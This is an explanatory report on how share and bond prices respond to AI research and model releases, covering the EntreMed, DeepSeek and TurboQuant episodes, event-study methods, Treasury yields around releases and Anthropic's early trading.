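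Across a portfolio of companies, GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of the first price response to news on about 90% of days. Nobody could have traded on that response, because it happened as soon as the news came out, but prices kept moving in the same direction for another one or two days. A portfolio that bought companies with good overnight news and shorted those with bad news made an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

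That would be an enormous return if trading were free, but the investor has to open and close both sides of the portfolio every day, which takes four trades. At 0.1% a trade, they would cost 0.4% a day, more than the profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the delay.

The strategy became less profitable over time. The table gives its annualized Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. The standard errors are approximations based on the length of each period.

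| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang report what they call suggestive evidence that prices became more efficient as investors adopted language models. The first and last figures differ by only about two standard errors. The first and largest fall came between late 2021 and 2022, so ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, can't have caused it, though some trading firms already used older language models.

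#### From headlines to patents and papers

A headline is much easier to interpret than a patent because it is short and a journalist or the company has already decided what matters. In the headline data, prices responded quickly to earnings reports and clinical trial results, whose meaning is fairly clear, but drifted more after news of presentations at specialised conferences and share trades by company insiders. GPT-4's advantage over the weaker GPT-3.5 in predicting the drift was largest for healthcare conferences. If technical subjects slow investors down even in a headline, the delay is probably longer for a full research paper.

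Longer documents can contain information that takes months to reach prices. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) used a language model to convert analysts' reports into numbers, and a second model to predict returns over the next 12 months from those numbers. The predictions worked best for large, established companies, which usually receive plenty of attention. Reports with high predicted returns often accompanied downgrades and falling share prices, so investors may have overreacted to bad news rather than missed good news. Such tests also need reports written after the language model's training data ended, because that data may otherwise include how the companies performed.

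The cost of reading patents has fallen. The US patent office grants roughly 6,000 patents a week. If each contains 15,000 tokens and a model costs $1 per million tokens, reading all of them costs about $90. By Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, much smaller pricing errors should now be worth correcting. But a fund still has to work out how an invention will affect profits, which takes more than understanding the text. And no reader, human or AI, can use a patent application before the patent office publishes it.

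No published study appears to have sorted companies into portfolios by their AI papers and tracked the portfolios' returns over months. A good study would record when each preprint appeared, judge its importance with a model trained only on earlier text, and compare returns before and after capable language models became widely available.

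## What happened to share prices after particular papers?

The evidence that prices absorb research slowly comes from averages over thousands of companies, which can't show how investors responded to any one paper. In three well-documented cases, a large price move came well after the research first appeared, around the time a newspaper story, a popular app or a company blog post brought it to a wider audience.

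### EntreMed and the cancer drugs

EntreMed was a small biotechnology company in Maryland with rights to two experimental cancer drugs, angiostatin and endostatin, which work by cutting off a tumour's blood supply. On 27 November 1997, *Nature* published a paper by the Boston surgeon Judah Folkman and colleagues, who had found that repeated doses of endostatin shrank tumours in mice without the tumours becoming resistant. US markets were closed that day for Thanksgiving. The next day, EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*.

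That gain had disappeared by the following spring. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about the two drugs. EntreMed's shares rose 330% on Monday, adding $509 million to the company's value, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998).

| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 1997 | First trading day after the *Nature* paper | $15.25 |
| 1 May 1998 | Last close before the front-page story | $12.06 |
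| 4 May 1998 | Highest price of the day | $85.00 |
| 4 May 1998 | Close | $51.81 |
| 8 May 1998 | End of the week | $33.25 |
| 12 November 1998 | The Wall Street Journal reports that other laboratories could not repeat Folkman's results | $24.88 |

By the end of the week, EntreMed's shares had kept about 53% of Monday's closing gain. After the bad news in November, they still had about 32% of it and cost twice as much as before the story. Even so, many investors lost money. Time's *Why Biotech Stocks Are Cheap* calculated that each of the company's 12 million shares changed hands four times on average that first week, at prices of up to $85.

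The economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev made the case famous in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001), which pointed out that *Nature* and several newspapers, including the New York Times itself, had reported the main finding more than five months earlier. They concluded that public attention had caused a lasting rise in the share price without any new information. At the time, EntreMed's finance chief told the Los Angeles Times that the shares had soared because the article made more people aware of the research.

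The story quoted James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, as saying that Folkman would cure cancer within two years. That quotation, which Watson later disputed, was the only part of the story that investors might reasonably have counted as news. But a scientist's enthusiasm about results in mice could hardly justify a fourfold increase in a company's value overnight.

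Investors valued nearly the same information at $12 on Friday and $52 on Monday, so at least one of those prices must have been badly wrong. Neither drug ever reached the US market, but that alone doesn't prove that $52 was too high, since a fair price for an experimental drug includes a large chance of failure.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

DeepSeek's V3 report, which contained the $5.6 million training cost that later alarmed investors, came out a month before Nvidia's shares fell. The table shows Nvidia's closing prices.

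| Date | Event | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and its technical report | $139.93 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and its paper; US markets are closed | – |
| 21 January | President Trump announces Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centres | $140.83 |
| 24 January | Last trading day before the fall | $142.62 |
| 26 January | DeepSeek's app becomes the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States | – |
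| 27 January | Nvidia loses about $590 billion in market value | $118.42 |
| 28 January | US searches for "DeepSeek" reach their peak | $128.99 |

Nvidia's 17% fall on 27 January was the largest one-day loss of market value by any company in US history. An investor who read the V3 report in December and immediately sold Nvidia short would have had no profit as of 24 January.

Companies that supply computing had most of the losses. Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell 17.4%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market Over China's Low-Cost, High-Quality AI Development*. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, but Nvidia made up roughly 6% of the index, so its fall alone accounted for about one percentage point of that drop. Milwaukee Independent reported that most US shares rose that day.

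#### Why did the fall come a week after R1?

R1 added to the evidence in the V3 report. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, V3 had seemed similar to other open models that were good but not quite at the frontier. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives R1's price as $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview, OpenAI's earlier version of o1. This was good evidence that a cheaply trained model could support the newest kind of AI, but it was public by 20 January, so it does not explain any of the final week's delay.

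Limited attention better explains that week. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that machine learning specialists discussed R1 immediately, while the wider public reaction peaked around 27 January. More than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app over the weekend before the fall. Yet some financial journalists had noticed DeepSeek earlier, and Fortune had written about the company the week before (Nusca, 2025).

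The app's popularity was new information, but it wasn't obviously bad news for Nvidia, because serving millions of new chatbot users takes chips. The download figures were a more direct threat to OpenAI, since they suggested that its customers would switch to a free competitor. They probably affected Nvidia's price mainly by drawing investors' attention to the cost figures.

Those who looked then had to work out what cheaper AI meant for chip demand, and even the direction was unclear. Suppose that a new method lets each chip do k times as much work and that the price of using AI falls by the same factor. If e is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price, the number of chips needed changes by this factor:

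chips needed after / chips needed before = k^(e − 1)

With a tenfold improvement, an elasticity of 0.5 would cut the number of chips needed by about two-thirds, an elasticity of 1 would leave the number unchanged, and an elasticity of 1.5 would roughly triple it. Nobody had a reliable estimate of this elasticity in January 2025, so an investor who understood DeepSeek's papers perfectly on the day they appeared might still not have known whether to buy or sell Nvidia shares. This uncertainty helps explain a delay, but not why so many investors settled on the pessimistic answer on the same Monday.

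#### Was it DeepSeek at all?

The Stargate announcement may have hidden an earlier response to R1. Nvidia rose about 4% the next day, 22 January, when some investors could already have been selling because of DeepSeek while others bought because of Stargate. Companies were also reporting quarterly earnings, so Taboga treats the price changes as descriptions rather than estimates of DeepSeek's effect.

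The newsletter Understanding AI doubted that DeepSeek caused the fall. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and R1 had been out for a week, which seemed too long for Wall Street not to have noticed it. The newsletter suggested that traders had learned of Trump's plan to put tariffs on chips made in Taiwan before he announced it later on 27 January. If the plan had surprised investors, Nvidia's shares might have fallen again after the announcement, but they did not.

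DeepSeek explains the pattern of losses better than a leak about tariffs does. AMD also relies on Taiwanese factories, but its shares fell only 6%. Apple, whose processors come from Taiwan too, rose 3%. Constellation Energy and Vistra, two power companies that investors had expected to supply data centres, fell 21% and 28%. Lower demand for computing would hurt power companies, while a tariff on chips would affect them only indirectly. A tariff leak may have made the fall in chip shares worse, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

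The best statistical evidence is in Zhao (2025), *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary paper mainly about companies that might use DeepSeek's models. It measures each company's exposure to generative AI by how often executives and analysts mentioned the technology on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. From 21 to 28 January, companies with high exposure had an abnormal return 1.2 percentage points higher than companies with low exposure, equivalent to about $200 billion in market value. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

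These results suggest that investors distinguished companies that buy AI from companies that sell it, rather than selling everything in a panic. The gains did not reverse over the following month. Zhao found no similar difference when sorting companies by how often their earnings calls mentioned tariffs, but that check excluded chipmakers, so it doesn't directly test the tariff explanation for Nvidia. The 733 companies with high exposure all responded to the same week's news, so the result is less certain than it would be with 733 independent observations.

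#### Was the response too large?

Nvidia regained 44% of its loss the next day. By 20 February its shares were at about $140, but they didn't close above the 24 January price until June, after a separate fall over tariffs. On the day of the first fall, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called the reaction "largely overdone", according to Fortune (2025).

Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different AI models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. These figures are consistent with an elasticity above 1, but they don't measure it, because models also became more capable and began to use more tokens per task.

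The evidence only partly supports Reinicke's conclusion in *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. Suppose investors thought Nvidia would be worth half as much if cheap training sharply reduced demand for chips. A 17% fall would then require the probability of that outcome to rise by only 34 percentage points. An outcome with a 34% chance fails to happen about two times in three, so Nvidia's later success can't show that the fear was unreasonable. The quick partial recovery is better evidence of overreaction, since little new information about chip demand appeared overnight.

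### TurboQuant and the memory makers

The third case has the longest gap between publication and price move. A team led by Google researchers posted the preprint *TurboQuant* (2025) on arXiv on 28 April 2025, and the ICLR conference accepted it in January 2026. Google publicised the method in a blog post on 24 March 2026. Shares in SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean companies that make much of the world's computer memory, then fell about 6% and nearly 5% respectively. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, called TurboQuant "Google's DeepSeek", according to Quartz.

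#### How the method works

When a language model writes a reply, it keeps notes on every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. These notes are lists of numbers called keys and values, and the memory that holds them is the key-value cache. TurboQuant stores each number less precisely:

1. Rotate each list of numbers at random, treating it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Rotation spreads out any unusually large number, so that the results follow a known bell-shaped distribution.
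2. Replace each number with the nearest value from a short fixed list. With two bits per number, the list has four values: −1.51, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.51, in units of the typical size. A 0.6 becomes 0.45, for example.
3. Reverse the rotation when the model needs the numbers again.

One version of the method uses an extra bit to correct a systematic error that rounding would otherwise introduce into the model's calculations.

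Models normally store these numbers with 16 bits each. The preprint reported no loss of quality at 3.5 bits, a 4.6-fold reduction in storage, and a marginal loss at 2.5 bits, a 6.4-fold reduction. The blog post *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026) advertised a reduction of "at least 6x". A reader of the preprint's abstract could have calculated nearly the same figure eleven months earlier.

The speed increase of up to eight times that the blog post also mentioned applied to only one step of the calculation and compared 4-bit numbers with 32-bit ones. Making the cache six times smaller reduces total memory use by less than that, because the model itself still takes up the same space. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Google's tests, needs about 13 gigabytes of cache for a text of 100,000 tokens, plus 16 gigabytes for the model. Storing the cache at 3 bits per number would reduce the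 total from 29 to about 18.5 gigabytes, or by a little over a third. The saving would be larger for a company that serves many users at once, because the users share one copy of the model but each need their own cache. TurboQuant doesn't reduce the memory needed for training.

#### The dispute over the experiments

Google's publicity also brought attention to complaints from other researchers. Jianyang Gao is the first author of RaBitQ, a 2024 method that also rotates the data before compressing it. Gao, in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, makes three objections:

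- The TurboQuant paper doesn't properly explain how similar the two methods are.
- It calls RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees "suboptimal" without giving any supporting argument.
- It compares their speeds unfairly. The TurboQuant team ran its own Python translation of RaBitQ on a single processor core, and TurboQuant on a powerful Nvidia A100 chip.

The third objection is the easiest to check. Gao quotes a May 2025 email in which a member of the TurboQuant team confirmed the single-core setup. The team promised to address the second and third objections after the conference but rejected the first, replying that random rotation was a standard technique. According to BestHub's *TurboQuant's Alleged Misconduct*, the team also argued that speed was irrelevant to its main claim.

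Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues showed in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026) that the basic version of TurboQuant is a special case of EDEN, a method the same six researchers published in 2022. EDEN multiplies the compressed numbers by a scaling factor chosen to reduce the error, while TurboQuant always sets that factor to 1. They repeated the accuracy experiments from the TurboQuant paper using TurboQuant's published code, and EDEN did better in every one.

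With lists of 128 numbers, EDEN reduced the basic version's error by only 0.13% to 2.25%, but it was often more accurate than the version with the extra correction bit, even when it used one bit fewer. Both groups of critics were defending their own earlier work, but others can check their mathematical claims and experiments.

The dispute mattered less to investors than to the researchers. The critics did not argue that compressing the cache was impossible. If they are right about the earlier methods, memory makers had faced the same threat since at least 2022, so a large fall in March 2026 is even harder to justify as a response to new information.

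#### What else was moving memory shares?

Memory shares were already falling before Google's post about TurboQuant on 24 March. Benzinga's *Micron Stock's Rally Looked Unstoppable* (2026) reported on 27 March that shares in Micron, an American memory maker, had fallen for six sessions in a row and lost more than 20%. At least two of those sessions came before the post, so it can't have started the decline.

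The largest falls in the US came two days after the post. On 26 March, Micron fell 7%, SanDisk 11%, Intel 6.5% and AMD 7.5%, according to The Financial News' *Will TurboQuant Burst the Semiconductor Bubble?* (2026). Intel and AMD mainly sell processors, so it isn't obvious why a method that saves memory would hurt them more than Samsung. Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, thought that shareholders were taking profits after a long rise and that TurboQuant had only added to the pressure to sell. His explanation fits the timing better than the theory that the blog post caused the whole fall.

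#### Would cheaper memory use raise demand?

Several Korean analysts told The Financial News that investors had overreacted. They argued that TurboQuant would make AI cheaper to run, so people would use more of it and memory makers would sell more. Kim Dong-won of KB Securities cited Nvidia as a precedent, saying its shares had passed their earlier level within a month of the DeepSeek fall. In fact, the shares came close to that level in February but did not pass it until June.

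The analysts' argument is weaker here than it was for DeepSeek, because the cache is only part of the cost of running a model. Suppose it accounts for 20% of that cost and TurboQuant makes it six times smaller. The total cost falls by about 17%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, use would rise by only about 31%, and the memory needed for caches would still fall by 78%:

1.31 / 6 ≈ 0.22

For total demand to rise, people would also have to use the spare memory in new ways. Youngjin Lee of Samsung Securities suggested that models could work with much longer texts and serve more users at the same time. A model that reads six times as much text at once would use up the whole saving.

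Demand for memory stayed high. Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026) reported in July that Apple had blamed memory costs for price increases and that SK Hynix and Samsung planned to expand production quickly. This suggests that fears of an imminent collapse in demand were wrong, but it doesn't show that TurboQuant raised demand. AI companies were building data centres rapidly anyway, and in March the method was still at the laboratory stage.

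### Late responses or overreactions?

The semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis rules out a large price move on old information, whether the move is a late correction or a mistake. To tell a late correction from a mistake, we have to know what information was new on the day of the move and what happened afterwards.

| | EntreMed | DeepSeek | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research first published | November 1997 | December 2024 (V3), 20 January 2025 (R1) | April 2025 |
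| Wider publicity | 3 May 1998 | 26–27 January 2025 | 24 March 2026 |
| Delay | 5 months | 1 month (V3), 1 week (R1) | 11 months |
| Price move after the publicity | EntreMed +330% | Nvidia −17% | SK Hynix −6%, Samsung −5% |
| New information on the day | Expert enthusiasm | App's popularity | Google's publicity |
| Afterwards | Kept about half the gain after a week | Regained 44% of the loss in a day | Memory demand still strong in July |

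EntreMed is the clearest case of overreaction to old information, at least at its $85 peak. Part of the rise may have been a late response to that information, because the shares kept some of the gain even after the discouraging report in November. But prices can also stay too high for months when many people want to own a fashionable share and few can or will sell it short.

The share-price reaction to DeepSeek looks more like a late response to real information, followed by a partial correction. The shares that fell were mostly those of companies that cheaper AI would plausibly hurt, and the shares that rose were mostly those of companies it would plausibly help. The delay was also much shorter than in the other two cases.

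The evidence that TurboQuant had a large effect on share prices is weak. Investors might have learned something from Google's publicity, since a company that buys enormous amounts of memory was promoting a way to need less of it. But the preprint had already been public for nearly a year, and the shares of at least one leading memory maker were already falling. Some of what looks like an overreaction to a paper may be an ordinary fall that journalists attributed to the paper.

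### The papers nobody remembers

All three cases are famous because prices moved, so we can't use them to estimate how often papers move prices. Suppose large technology companies publish 2,000 papers a year, and some closely related share falls at least 5% on 1% of trading days. Even if no paper had any effect, about 20 a year would appear on the day of such a fall by chance. If journalists wrote about only those 20, their readers would conclude that AI papers regularly cause crashes. The number of coincidences would be higher, because a fall two days after publication can also seem like a response.

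Nvidia's shares did not collapse when DeepSeek published the V3 report, and the TurboQuant preprint caused no known fall in memory shares in April 2025. Someone collecting anecdotes would miss both examples. If R1 had attracted less attention and Google had never written its blog post, few people would now consider either document relevant to share prices.

In a fair test, researchers choose the events before they look at the prices. *Investor Reaction to Financial Disclosures Across Topics* (2018) does this for 8-K filings, the reports in which US companies must disclose important events. It uses software to sort a large collection of filings by subject, then calculates the average abnormal return for each subject, giving filings equal weight whether or not they moved prices. Kogan and colleagues' patent study has the same advantage, because it includes every patent granted to the listed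 companies in its sample.

Zhao's study of DeepSeek classifies companies as exposed or unexposed by a rule based on earlier data, so it doesn't single out companies whose share prices happened to move. But Zhao chose DeepSeek partly because the market had reacted more strongly to it than to earlier open models, so the results are weak evidence of how a typical release affects share prices.

A pharmaceutical study by Dang, Motohashi and Zhao found sizable price reactions to scientific papers, but it left out papers that never led to a patent. AI papers may also have smaller effects on the share prices of the companies that publish them, because AI methods are harder to protect than drugs.

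An equivalent study of AI would start with every paper from listed companies, whether or not it attracted attention, and record when each first became public. The average return would probably reveal little. If the average effect were 0.05% and daily returns had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the study would need about 12,500 independent papers for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Good news for one company and bad news for another could also cancel out in the average.

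Counting large moves would be more practical. If a share price moves by at least 5% on 1% of ordinary days, 1,000 independent papers should coincide with about ten such moves by chance. Finding 25 would be strong evidence that some of the papers mattered, even if nobody could say which ones. Repeating the count for the days when newspapers or company blogs first covered the same papers would help show whether investors respond to the research or to the publicity.

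## Can market prices reveal AI progress that patents and papers miss?

Customers testing a new model, suppliers seeing orders rise and analysts tracking hiring each know something about an AI company's progress. When investors trade on such information, the share price combines their judgements every day, without the company having to disclose its methods. Prices could therefore respond to an advance that never appears in a patent or paper.

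Market prices seem to respond to AI progress, but it is hard to tell from a price how capable AI has become. For example, bond yields have tended to fall around major model releases, and economists disagree about whether this means investors expect more economic growth or less.

### What else moves a share price

A simple formula for the value of a share shows the difficulty:

price = D / (r − g)

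A share is worth $100 if shareholders expect it to pay $4 in cash next year, expect that cash to grow 4% a year, and require an 8% return. If interest rates fall and the required return drops to 7.2%, the share is worth $125. A better AI model could produce the same 25% rise by increasing the expected cash or its growth, but so could a competitor's mistake.

An advance can also lower share prices, either because competitors copy it or because it reduces demand for suppliers' products. Nvidia's shareholders feared such a drop in demand after DeepSeek released R1, and memory makers' shareholders feared one after TurboQuant.

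Regulation affects prices as well. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they covered. Shares that tended to rise with unexpected news in the "misinformation" category returned about 0.5% a month more than shares that tended to fall, after adjusting for other known risks. The category's peaks mostly coincided with AI policy news, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, so Shen thinks investors were responding to clearer rules. This interpretation is tentative because Shen tested four categories and found a reliable effect in only one.

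### Which companies gained from ChatGPT?

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, first published in 2023, Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied share prices after the release of ChatGPT. They estimated each company's exposure, meaning how many of its employees' tasks generative AI could do. After the release, shares in companies with high exposure returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in companies with low exposure. Over ten trading days, that difference would add up to about 4 percentage points.

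Investors therefore quickly distinguished companies that AI was likely to affect from those it wasn't. OpenAI had released ChatGPT without a research paper, so a count of papers would have missed the release. But investors were responding to a product that anyone could try. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before that release, and these results don't show that share prices reflected that progress.

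The results are also weak evidence of how quickly AI was improving, because they compare companies with one another, and exposure can help or harm a company. A software firm might save on salaries or lose customers who can now write their own software. Eisfeldt and colleagues found wide variation even within industries.

### Why AI might change interest rates

Government bonds avoid some of these problems because their payments don't depend on any company's profits. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first posted in January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected AI to transform the economy would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

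They give two reasons. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction also have less reason to save, because they may not be alive to spend the money. A standard equation includes both effects:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and σ is the uncertainty about growth. δ is the yearly probability of an event that makes money irrelevant, such as extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs savings.

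If γ is 2 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5% a year, the interest rate should rise by six percentage points. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one more point. Because changes that large would be easy to see, Chow and colleagues took the low long-term rates of early 2023 as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They also found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates.

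The last term in the equation has the opposite effect. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates.

### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested how interest rates respond to news about AI. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They tracked the yields on US Treasury bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at its current price and holding it until it matures.

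Bond yields fell around the releases. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted for about six weeks afterward. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some outsiders get early access to models. For example, METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. If yields fell because knowledge of the new models had spread, bond prices contained information that hadn't yet appeared in any public test or paper. But other news in those weeks could have caused the fall.

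#### Could it be chance?

Many things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards in time. They also divided the releases into two groups using predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus. For 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, which they treated as good news about the pace of progress. For the other 13, it moved later.

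The table gives p-values, each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. They are adjusted because Andrews and Farboodi tested many bonds at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
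| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The shifted-yield tests leave out releases after early July 2025, because they need many months of later data.

The evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases over the shorter window and weaker over the longer one. The first version of the study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, and the result held with more data. Yields also fell around the good-news releases of 2025, although one year has too few releases for a precise estimate.

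Overlapping windows make the effect harder to isolate. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, and each of the longer windows lasts 61 trading days. Those 16 windows add up to 976 trading days, but a year has only about 250, so a typical day in 2025 fell within nearly four of them. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the releases' effects, but it assumes that yields respond the same way to every release.

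Share prices did not show the same pattern. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved about as much around the 30 releases as around random dates, so anyone using Nvidia's share price to follow the progress of AI models would have found little sign of the releases.

### Does a fall in yields mean good news or bad?

Under the simplest economic model, the fall in yields means investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that an average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, if γ is 2, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Both changes have the same effect on the interest rate, because 2 × 0.049 = 0.098.

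If each of the 30 releases had the average effect, together they would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points. That is most of a normal 2% growth rate, and it would be a strange response to evidence that AI was improving faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

#### Who gets the gains

The simple model treats everyone as one average investor. Caleb Maresca argues in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) that AI may move wealth towards people who own shares. People without shares may expect lower wages and save more in safe bonds, so yields can fall even as the economy grows faster. Ricardo Caballero argues in a 2026 paper on the AI boom that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger part of their money than others do and so push interest rates down.

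The results in Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) fit these explanations better than the simple model. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open models may spread the gains from AI more widely than closed models, whose profits go mainly to their owners. If yields depended only on capability, it is hard to see why they would rise for open models and fall for closed ones.

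#### Better public finances

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster economic growth makes government bonds more valuable because tax revenue rises much more than public spending, which leaves more money to repay the debt. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points.

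In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over fifteen days. By Kung and colleagues' estimate, an increase in expected productivity growth of only about 0.013 points would be enough to explain that:

0.1 × 9/70 ≈ 0.013

This explanation requires a much smaller change in beliefs than the simple model does, and under it, the fall in yields reflects good news about AI. But if US debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because Kung and colleagues expect much of the effect to come through lower inflation, which default insurance doesn't cover. Around the good-news releases, however, expected inflation fell only at long maturities, and the evidence for that fall was weak.

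#### The missing rise after bad news

None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news about AI but didn't rise after bad news. Investors may have seen even the disappointing models as modest progress. On a different Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases with bad news, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

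The dispute matters to forecasters because the same ten-basis-point fall in yields could mean that investors expect slightly faster growth, slower growth or a different distribution of wealth. Yields are also too noisy for judging a single model release. If daily changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 6 basis points, the yield will typically move by about 46 basis points over 60 trading days even if no new model is released.

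### When the leading developers had no share price

For most of the period these studies cover, investors could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on a stock exchange. They could only trade shares in those companies' investors, suppliers and competitors, and the prices of those shares reflect an AI developer's progress very weakly. Suppose a company worth $2.5 trillion owns 10% of a private developer worth $900 billion. If an unpublished advance makes the developer 20% more valuable, the owner's stake gains $18 billion, or about 0.7% of the owner's value. The owner's share price can easily move that much on an ordinary day.

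Suppliers' share prices have a different weakness as indicators of AI progress. A chipmaker earns more when a developer buys more chips, whether the extra chips go toward a better model or make up for inefficient training.

Private investors put a value on these companies only when a company raises money or shareholders sell privately. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $183 billion in December 2025. In late May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its shares didn't trade on a stock exchange between those dates, so a researcher can't match the fivefold increase to particular models or papers.

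Other companies' documents supplied some of the missing information. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, notes that a competitor's prospectus disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. Such a contract shows how much computing a developer plans to buy, but not what the developer has achieved with it.

Prediction markets also gave Anthropic a rough public price before it listed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's implied value fell by only about 4% when investors learned that its revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz thought traders already knew that Anthropic's models had temporarily become less competitive. If so, the price had responded to the models' relative capability before the financial results came out.

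### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The table combines prices from two EconoTimes reports and one from the news aggregator AiSeek.

| Date | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Price in the initial offering | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 |
| Week of 23 November | Lowest price | $73.85 |
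| 30 November | Close, after a 15.9% rise that day | $106.45 |
| 3 December | Record high during trading | $123.18 |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell about 13% in their first half hour of trading, from $111.50 to around $97. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% the same day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the shares reached a record on 3 December. By then they had risen 67% from their low of the previous week.

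It is too early to say what these movements reveal about AI. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) mentions debates about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development, all in the same few days. The price of a newly listed share also depends on how many shares can be traded and when early investors can sell.

An event study would not yet be reliable either. Anthropic's shares rose 10.98% on 27 November, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The abnormal return was about 8.7% if the shares normally move in line with the index, or about 6.4% if they normally move twice as much. Anthropic had traded for only five days before that, too few to estimate reliably how much its shares move with the index.

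#### What investors can learn from the prospectus

A company must also publish a prospectus to list its shares. US securities rules require the company to describe any patents material to its business, but they don't require it to reveal trade secrets. It can therefore warn investors that it depends on secret methods without describing them. This matters for a developer such as Anthropic, which patents very little.

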